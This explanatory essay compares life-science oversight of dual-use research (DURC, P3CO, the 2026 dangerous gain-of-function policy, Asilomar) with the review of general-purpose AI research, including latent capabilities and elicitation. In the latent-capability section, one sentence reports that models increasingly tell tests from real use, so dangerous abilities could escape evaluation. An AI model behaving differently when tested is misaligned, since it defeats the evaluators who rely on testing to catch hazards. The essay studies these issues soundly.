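# Reviewing AI research for dangerous capabilities before they appear: lessons from life-science oversight

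## What does it mean to review research before it is dangerous?

In early 2001, Australian scientists looking for a contraceptive to control rodents published a paper on a modified mousepox virus. The virus killed many of the mice it infected, including mice that were vaccinated or genetically resistant to the disease. Readers worried that someone could use the same approach to make smallpox and other pox viruses deadlier.

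Reviewing research before it is dangerous means judging work that has a legitimate aim but produces knowledge other people might later use to do harm. A committee, funder or editor has to decide whether a project should go ahead, change or stop, when the harm depends on further steps that nobody has taken and perhaps nobody ever will. Some life scientists have worked under such review since the 1970s, at first because of worries about accidents. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, traces how the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed widened concern in the United States from who holds dangerous pathogens to what people might learn from published research. AI developers now face a similar question about work that makes their systems better at many things at once.

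### Dual-use research and general-purpose AI research

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. Nearly all of biology fits that description. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) points out that a kitchen knife also has both legitimate and harmful uses. It would be strange to hold the knife's manufacturer responsible for a stabbing.

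A US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), therefore defined a smaller category in 2007, dual use research of concern (DURC). According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board wanted to make clear that only a small set of experiments should raise significant issues. DURC is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2012 federal policy raised the threshold to a "significant threat with broad potential consequences".

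"Reasonably anticipate" requires reviewers to make a forecast, and "directly" limits it to harms only a few steps from the research. They have to predict how people will behave, as well as microbes. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* argues that it is hard to know how anyone might misuse a given piece of knowledge without extraordinary insight into the plans of hostile actors.

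General-purpose AI is harder to fit into this scheme. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. General-purpose AI research is work on methods, training or scale that improves ability across many tasks, without a single use in view. A virologist's proposal specifies an organism and usually a trait, whereas a proposal for a better way to train language models has no equivalent target. An improvement that helps a model write proofs may also help it find flaws in software. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would nonetheless classify research on powerful generative models as DURC, though they grant that the generality of these models makes their risks far less predictable. If all research on powerful models is "of concern", the category loses the narrow scope that NSABB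 intended.

### Two senses of latent capability

A dangerous ability can be latent in a model, meaning that the model has it but no user or tester has drawn it out yet. It can also be latent in research that is bringing it within reach, before any existing system has it.

There is good evidence that models have abilities that testing has not elicited. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports an observation by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models that fail a test with a minimal set-up often succeed once testers give them tools or a better set-up, so a failure partly reflects how the model was tested. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models that had completed only their initial training matched or outperformed their further-trained versions when researchers allowed enough attempts at each problem.

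Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula that helps to explain this. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x. Suppose developers then train the model to earn a reward R, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the original. The ideal result is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

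where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies what is already there. Say the original model gives some common answer 10,000 times as often as a rare one. The rare answer overtakes it once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is about 9.2. An ability can then seem to come from nowhere although the model had it all along. A response whose original probability is zero, however, stays at zero whatever the reward.

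Language models give almost every response a probability above zero, so Li and Liu's practical test is whether a model can produce the behaviour within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Capability elicitation is training that makes reachable behaviour more frequent, while capability creation brings new behaviour within reach, for instance through search, tools or new information. The line between them depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the computing budget, so there is no sharp boundary between the two senses of "latent". Elicitation can also be dangerous, because someone bent on misuse may gain little from an ability that appears once in 10,000 tries but a great deal from one that appears every time.

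The distinction still matters to a reviewer because it determines what there is to examine. If an ability is latent in a model, testers can look for it, though a negative result proves little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on what a model could do. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. If the ability is latent in the research, there is nothing to test, and the reviewer has only a plan, some earlier results and the judgement of experts. Biologists who assess a proposal to modify a pathogen are usually in that position, which is the main reason to consult their record.

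### Where a review can act

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison divided a research project into five stages: planning, funding, conduct, dissemination and translation into products.

When researchers choose a question, they know only their aim and the published work they would build on. They would lose almost nothing by dropping the idea. Outsiders rarely see this stage, but governments and funders shape it when they decide which lines of work to support. Rappert thinks reviewers have neglected this opportunity to intervene. The 2005 papers on the sequence and reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, for example, followed a long series of funded and published studies, and someone could have questioned the whole series well before the final manuscripts reached the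 journals. Reviewers have mostly assessed one experiment or manuscript at a time.

A grant proposal describes the organism, the methods, the laboratory, the people and the results the applicants hope for, but it can't include the actual results. A funder can reject the proposal, remove one experiment or attach conditions to the rest. Under the policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, scientists who apply for federal life-science funds must state in writing whether their work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait; the dangerous kind, roughly, makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. An independent body is to review uncertain cases, within 90 days where practicable. Funding rules bind only those who seek the funds, and the policy's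 drafters concede that stopping such work at every US organisation would take further legislation.

Once experiments start, they can produce unexpected results. The mousepox team was trying to make rodents infertile and produced a lethal virus. When this happens, a laboratory can still redesign the work, tighten security, restrict who takes part or stop altogether, but the team already has the knowledge and perhaps the organism. The July 2026 policy requires federally funded investigators to stop immediately if their work may have become DGOF research, and to notify the funder within 24 hours.

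At publication, the editor can see the whole result but can change only its wording, level of detail, timing and audience. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the workshop that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, and that if one gets this far, earlier oversight must have failed. Other participants noted that scientists can bypass even this check by posting papers online before peer review.

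Charo's final stage is translation, where export controls and licence terms can limit who uses a product. The equivalent stage in AI is the release of a model, when developers can test a finished system rather than review a proposal. They can restrict access later if the model runs on their own servers, but if they publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they cannot recall the copies.

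As research progresses, reviewers know more about it but can change less. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### Who does the reviewing

Most of the bodies with a long record are American. The oldest is the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) established in October 1974 to advise its director on gene-splicing research (NIH, *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*). NIH later renamed it and extended its work to other emerging biotechnologies (NIH, 2019). Universities and other institutions have their own committees. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) distinguishes biosafety committees, which review gene-splicing work under NIH guidelines, from institutional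 review entities, which look for dual-use concerns.

The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 1996 and regulates who may possess, use and transfer listed pathogens and toxins. NSABB, which has met since 2005, has up to 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Its charter, on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, gives it only the power to advise.

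In 2017 the health department adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. A department-level group used it to examine proposals, before funding, that involved enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely and cause serious illness in people. The July 2026 policy replaces the guidance on which the framework was based. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks how well the agencies decide which research to approve or reject, but does not make those decisions itself.

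### Four outcomes, and why they are hard to tell apart

Any review ends in one of four ways.

| | The work carried serious danger | The work did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged it in time | Correct flag | False alarm |
| Reviewers did not | Miss | Correct clearance |

This table is very hard to fill in. By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to the P3CO group. GAO reports that three went forward only after some of the work was changed or removed, and that the fourth received no funding. To find out whether those flags were correct, someone would have had to carry out the original plans and see what followed, which is what the reviewers meant to prevent. The record can't settle the question either, because a project is altered or stopped and no disaster follows whether the flag was correct or a false alarm.

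It is nearly as hard to tell whether research was rightly cleared. Rappert reports that of 74,000 biology manuscripts the Nature Publishing Group received between 2005 and 2008, 28 stood out as having dual-use potential, and the editors rejected none of them for that reason. One would expect such figures if danger is rare, but also if editors seldom recognise it. A miss becomes visible only when harm occurs and investigators can trace it to the research, and the cause may remain disputed even when the harm is very large. None of the literature that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed knew of none either, while the eighth held that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

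Lost benefits are just as invisible. If a false alarm ends a project that would have led to a vaccine, nobody notices that the vaccine is missing. Much therefore depends on what reviewers assume when they cannot tell whether a project is dangerous. Charo described a range of approaches, from "promotional" ones, which treat a technology as safe until a specific hazard appears, to "preventive" ones, which treat it as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. The closer reviewers are to the preventive end, the more their mistakes will tend to be false alarms rather than missed hazards.

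Reviewers' judgments can sometimes be checked against later events. Another laboratory may do the work they stopped, or a restriction may lapse without the feared harm appearing. These checks require public accounts of what reviewers feared and decided, which have been scarce. In 2014 Rappert could find only fragmentary figures, and in January 2026 GAO was still recommending that the health department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews.

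## How do life-science reviewers decide which research is of concern?

Since 2004 the United States has had five main schemes for identifying life-science research of concern. They differ in which organisms they cover, which changes to an organism count, and how bad the possible harm has to be. Wolinetz (2024), a former science-policy official at NIH, told the Senate that officials had created each of the policies then in place in reaction to the threat they perceived at the time, though never in haste.

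### The seven experiments of the Fink report

In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink report. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss with informed colleagues before starting the work, or at least before publishing it in full. They were experiments that would:

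- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list describes changes to a microbe and names no organisms, so it did not go out of date when a new virus appeared. The mousepox experiment of 2001 fits the first item, because the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. But the list also covers much ordinary medical research. Microbiologists who study drug resistance often produce resistant bacteria, and vaccine developers need to know what would make their vaccines fail.

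That breadth was tolerable because a match led only to a discussion. The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review such work first and pass hard cases to a national body. The government set up NSABB on the committee's advice, and the board's 2007 definition of DURC then narrowed the range of research considered to be of concern.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

In March 2012 the government turned the idea into a rule for the agencies that fund research, and again narrowed which research it covered. According to the National Academies, the policy covered a project only if it involved at least one of 15 named agents and toxins and one of seven experimental effects. The list included anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola, highly pathogenic bird flu, botulinum toxin and foot-and-mouth disease. The effects resembled those in the Fink report, but the drafters replaced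 weaponisation with greater stability or ability to spread. They also added making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent on the list. If a project met both conditions, reviewers still had to judge whether it met the DURC definition.

The researcher and the funding agency then drew up a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could limit where and how the results appeared, or ask the researchers to leave out details voluntarily. In extreme cases the agency could refuse funding, classify the work or end the grant. By June 2017 no agency had reported a plan that used voluntary omissions. A second policy, in 2014, gave much of this work to universities and other research institutions. It required each to have a committee, called an institutional review entity, that assessed possible DURC, wrote the plans, checked that laboratories followed them and kept the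 funding agency informed. Both policies aimed to supervise risky research without banning it.

The 15 agents and seven effects made 105 combinations to consider, and a researcher could complete the first half of the test in a minute by checking whether an agent was on the list. But work on any other organism passed without review, however alarming the plan. The list included both smallpox viruses but not mousepox, so the mousepox experiment that had caused much of the worry would have fallen outside the policy. Work on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS would also have fallen outside it.

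### Pathogens that could cause a pandemic

In 2013 the health department added a special review for experiments that might enable H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. After a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS while it worked out a broader rule. The result was the P3CO framework of December 2017.

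P3CO had no list of agents. It covered pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or virulent and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. Pathogens circulating in nature did not count as enhanced, whatever their pandemic potential, and the framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If it looked fundable, staff at the funding agency decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they sent the proposal to a group at the health department. The group considered, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It could recommend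 funding, funding with conditions, or refusal, but the agency made the final decision.

"Reasonably anticipated" is a test of what a knowledgeable person would expect. Good intentions did not exempt an applicant from review, and a remote possibility was not enough to trigger it. But the phrase had no numerical threshold, and the funding agency's staff had to apply it before the specialists saw a proposal. Only a handful of proposals reached the department's group. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says that no other department set up such a procedure, although the White House guidance applied to all agencies that funded this research.

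### The two categories of May 2024

In May 2024 the White House combined the DURC and P3CO policies into one, with a category for each.

Category 1 succeeded DURC. It kept DURC's method of matching agents against experimental effects but applied it to far more agents. It covered every pathogen and toxin on the select-agent list and a number of other high-risk pathogens. The research institution and the funding agency shared oversight.

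Category 2 succeeded P3CO and set a lower threshold. A pathogen now only had to be likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, and an experiment could also qualify by weakening people's existing immunity. Whatever the starting organism, the test was whether the enhanced pathogen might significantly threaten public health, the working of health systems or national security. Such proposals also went to the funding agency's parent department, if it had one.

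The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The replacement took 441 days. In the meantime, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted, it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered. NIH used an interim definition that, according to University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covered any work that might lead to disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or helping it to spread.

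### What the policy of July 2026 bans

The policy of 20 July 2026 replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 together. The United States Government no longer funds DGOF research at all. A project falls into this category if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
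2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent;
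7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are almost exactly the seven effects from 2012, but the list of 15 agents is gone. A biological agent is now any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources, a definition that, read literally, includes bread mould.

Almost all the narrowing therefore depends on the second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Releasing hazardous information can also count.

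A second category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after a federal body has reviewed it to ensure that it is not DGOF research. An outcome counts as a potential result if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it to occur "with a non-trivial likelihood", even if they are not confident that it will. If they think it technically possible but highly unlikely, the project needs no federal review.

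A project can go ahead if the outcome is very unlikely, needs review if the likelihood is more than trivial, and cannot receive federal money if the likelihood is substantial. The policy's drafters gave no figures for these levels and did not define "substantial risk". Two competent reviewers could therefore agree that an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of producing a resistant microbe and still disagree about whether to review it or deny it federal money.

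The criteria also set no minimum for how likely serious harm to society must be. Let p be the chance that a project produces one of the seven outcomes, and h the chance that the outcome then leads to such harm, so that the project's overall chance of causing it is p × h. "Non-trivial likelihood" sets a minimum for p, but h is covered only by the word "could". If p is 30 per cent and h is one in a million, the overall chance is about one in three million, and reviewers could disagree about whether to flag the project depending on how cautious they are.

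The drafters were also unclear about benefits, although the United States Government calls the policy a "single, clear standard" in its explanation of it. They describe DGOF research as work that should not go ahead in any circumstance, but in a footnote to the definition they tell readers to weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

### From the researcher's signature to the review body

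The process starts with a written attestation by the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

If the work may be DGOF or potential DGOF research, the investigator weighs its risks and benefits with the institutional review entity before submitting the proposal. This committee must have at least five members with life-science expertise, and no member may have a conflict of interest in the research they review. If the funding agency is seriously considering the proposal, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan. The plan describes how they will change the experiments to avoid DGOF research and what safeguards they will use, such as tighter cybersecurity or restricted laboratory access.

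The funding agency checks the attestations in all the proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous work that applicants have missed. It sends potential DGOF research to a single independent third-party review body that serves the whole government. Under P3CO, the health department reviewed projects that its own agencies wanted to fund. The new body is to include specialists in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can share information with it. It aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days for emergencies and matters critical to national security. The funding agency still makes the decision. The body must publish its members' names and an annual account of its recommendations, which would be a clear improvement on P3CO.

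After funding begins, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following its plan. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must also look for DGOF and potential DGOF research that they fund from other sources, and report it annually. Organisations that take no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to do the same. The Congressional Research Service cites a consultancy's estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

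Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

### Audits and penalties

Most applicants will presumably attest that their work is not dangerous. Each year the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of these negative attestations, chosen at random, but there is no minimum. Even at the full rate, a wrong attestation would have only a one-in-four chance of being audited. A laboratory that signed one wrong attestation a year for three years would have about a 58 per cent chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.75³), and the auditors would still have to spot the mistake.

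An investigator or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole institution. New grants and contracts must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue anyone who obtains its money through false statements.

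Investigators can face these penalties for failing to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody anticipated, as well as for lying. Flagging harmless work carries no penalty, although it delays the applicant and may lose them the grant. A university's lawyers will therefore favour flagging when in doubt. This will probably lead to more false alarms, and scientists will quietly drop or redesign some projects before any reviewer sees them, which no audit of attestations would detect.

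### Do the review body and the guidance exist yet?

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to establish the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to research institutions. Another passage allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for the agencies' implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 90-day and 120-day periods and states that projects NIH had already flagged as potential DGOF research will stay paused until both the body and the guidance are in place.

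In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed these projects as paused and NIH's own requirements as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines. Without the review body, potential DGOF research cannot be approved, so the pause works like a ban.

### One tuberculosis study under every rule

Suppose a laboratory wants to learn how the tuberculosis bacterium survives a standard antibiotic, so that doctors can choose better drugs. The team expects some of the bacteria to become resistant during the work, as they already do in patients. The laboratory must always follow the ordinary biosafety rules, but whether it needs further review depends on which year's policy applies.

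| Rule | Does it cover the study? | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Yes | Resistance to a useful antibiotic is one of the seven changes | Discussion with informed colleagues |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | No | Tuberculosis is not among the 15 agents | None |
| P3CO, 2017 | No | Resistance alone adds neither transmissibility nor virulence | None |
| May 2024 policy | No | The guidance exempts tuberculosis from Category 1, and resistance alone does not meet Category 2 | None |
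| July 2026 policy | Perhaps | Resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes | Federal review, or a ban |

Under the 2026 policy, the team can hardly deny that resistance has a non-trivial likelihood, because it expects resistance to appear. The decision then depends on the potential harm to society. The team could argue that tuberculosis spreads slowly, that doctors have other drugs, and that resistant strains are already common in patients, so one more in a secure laboratory would change little. A nervous university official could answer that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year and that a resistant strain is harder to treat. The first argument seems much stronger, but the policy gives no clear basis for rejecting the second. The risk of suspension is real, since about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news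 site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Small changes to a study's design can also change the decision. A team that studies only bacteria that were already resistant when they came from patients confers no new resistance, so its study should not count as DGOF research. But if the team sets out to produce resistant bacteria, it "seeks" that outcome, and an official who believed that serious harm could follow would have to treat the study as DGOF research. The review body could not then approve it.

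### What lists and risk tests each gain and lose

Writing for a federation of scientific societies, Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier oversight frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the 2026 policy centres on the possible consequences of the research. This slightly overstates the difference, because P3CO already had no list of agents and the 2026 policy still has a list of outcomes, although the first outcome is broad enough to cover most dangerous results.

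A big advantage of a list-based rule is that it is easy to apply. Two universities will agree on whether a laboratory has anthrax, and an inspector can check. This lets the authorities keep a register of who works with the listed agents and where. In 2023, the register under the select-agent rules, which remain in force alongside the new policy, had 226 organisations and 8,599 people on it.

But a list can include only what its writers have thought of. The law requires officials to review the select-agent list at least every two years, which helps with newly discovered diseases but not with an organism that nobody has made yet. If a microbe's name alone triggers review, reviewers examine harmless work on a notorious microbe and miss riskier work on an obscure relative. The DURC policies avoided much of the needless review by adding the seven effects, but they did nothing to catch the riskier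 work on unlisted relatives.

A risk-based rule can cover obscure relatives of known pathogens and organisms that do not exist yet. In principle, it can also clear harmless work on a dangerous pathogen. But it relies on a forecast instead of a fact, and the first person to make that forecast is the scientist who wants the grant. The wording of a proposal also matters more. One applicant may write of measuring how bacteria survive a drug, and another of selecting for resistance, when both plan much the same work. The Congressional Research Service warns that people could interpret a definition in ways that let research continue outside the policy. It adds that a broad definition may affect research that raises no safety or security concerns, while a narrow one may have little effect.

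The harm a broad test can do depends on what happens once a study is flagged. The Fink committee combined a very broad test with a mild consequence, so a mistaken flag took up about an afternoon of the researchers' time. The DURC policies required more work from researchers but covered far fewer projects. The 2026 policy combines a test nearly as broad as Fink's with a funding ban and penalties of up to five years, so each mistaken flag can do much more damage. A vague test is reasonable when a flag only starts a discussion, but a ban needs clearer limits.

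The 2024 policy was meant to combine a list for the more routine cases with a risk test for possible pandemics. It might have worked well, but the executive order came a day before the policy was due to start, so there is almost no experience to judge it by.

### Canada and Germany

Canada has gone further than the United States by applying its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act to companies as well as universities, whoever pays for the work. The law sorts pathogens into risk groups, and organisations that want a research licence must explain how they will identify dual-use risks in their projects. Canada therefore uses a list to decide who needs a licence, and leaves the judgement about particular experiments largely to the licence holder. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) found that guidance from Canada, Australia and China was comparable to most of the extra US precautions for high-risk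 agents and research. GAO compared documents but did not evaluate how far each country enforces them.

Germany relies more on advice. In 2014 the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, asked research institutions to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research in any discipline. Researchers bring doubtful projects to these committees, which advise them on whether and how to proceed. This is close to the Fink committee's idea of a broad test followed by a discussion.

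No international body has the power to make these systems consistent. The National Academies recall the Fink committee's warning that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

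## When did scientists raise an alarm before any harm, and were they right?

Governments and their advisers wrote all the rules described so far, but in two cases scientists in the field gave the first warning, before the research had hurt anyone. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. In 2024 another group asked that nobody ever create "mirror life", which some of them had hoped to create themselves. Gene splicing turned out to be far safer than the first group had feared, but nobody yet knows whether the second group is right.

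### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from bacteria to the DNA of a monkey virus called SV40. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and it had contaminated some early batches of polio vaccine. That June his student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. The hybrid DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a laboratory could spread cancer this way.

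Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy that followed, tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the part of the work that involved *E. coli*. In January 1973 he gathered about 100 scientists to review what they knew about viruses and cancer. They found no good evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans, and no sign of extra cancers among the millions of people who had received the contaminated vaccine.

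By then gene splicing had become much easier, and biologists could join DNA from almost any two species. At a conference in June 1973 the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for one day in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
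- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could carry it into other cells and multiply there.

They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which became the RAC, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They had no evidence that such experiments had harmed anyone, but they argued that nobody could yet estimate the danger and that scientists should wait until somebody could. Many colleagues protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

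### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries attended. Sixteen journalists also attended, having agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

Three working groups had drafted proposals, and they disagreed about how dangerous the work was. The group on bacteria wanted detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience. Most of the virus group thought the existing precautions for tumour viruses were enough, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wanted safer carriers for the DNA first. The third group assigned experiments that used random pieces of mammalian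 DNA to the highest hazard class, which dismayed the researchers who would have to find scarce high-security laboratories.

Sydney Brenner of Cambridge helped break the deadlock by championing the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how government agencies might take over setting the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

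The organisers wrote a statement overnight, proposing that work resume under safeguards but that some experiments still wait. Only four or five people voted against it the next day. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions. The RAC held its first meeting the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

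### How the 1976 guidelines matched containment to risk

The scientists at Asilomar had agreed that the greater an experiment's estimated risk, the stronger the barriers around it should be. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that turned this principle into detailed rules. They banned some experiments and set two required levels of containment for each of the others.

Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, a laboratory with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not readily settle in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same weakening, confirmed by feeding tests in animals. The weakened strains gave some protection even if the physical barriers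 failed. If an accident released a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten would be expected to survive.

The survival figures were measurable, but the risks they were matched against were mostly guesses. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson describes the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

At first the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a board of local people to study it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and no member knew anything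 about the subject beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board came close to what the experts had decided, recommending that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

### Testing the fears and loosening the rules

For the feared epidemic to happen, *E. coli* K-12 would have to escape, survive and either become dangerous itself or pass dangerous genes to other bacteria. Scientists could check several of these steps. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb the results. In June 1977 specialists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that they agreed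 K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned a more direct test of whether the research was dangerous. They would put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and see whether mice exposed to the bacteria caught the virus. In May 1977 an opponent who feared the research sued to stop the experiment, which was to take place in a secure building at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The lawsuit delayed it for ten months, until the judge declined to block it in March 1978 (Smith 1978, *Mack v. Califano*). Mice that swallowed the living bacteria did not become infected.

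The guidelines were even slower to change. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months, partly because their drafters had consulted too few experts on infection. But NIH had included no procedure for revising them. Each change had to go through public hearings, environmental impact statements and a closely interested health department, and the first revision took thirty months. It included a procedure for further changes, and the rules then loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main steps for Congress.

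| In force or published | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most experiments; no federal rules for those that seemed least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies; many scientists had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells; simpler notification |
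| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Some of the people who had raised the alarm later wanted to loosen the rules further. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had attended, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC rejected the proposal and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for the version that took effect that April.

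The 1976 guidelines remained in force after the fear that led to them had faded. On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace them and accepted comments until 19 October. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, and reduces the paperwork for low-risk research. The wider scope is sensible, because the 1976 guidelines applied only to research that used gene splicing, and a natural pathogen can be far more dangerous than a harmless bacterium with one added gene.

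### Was recombinant DNA a false alarm?

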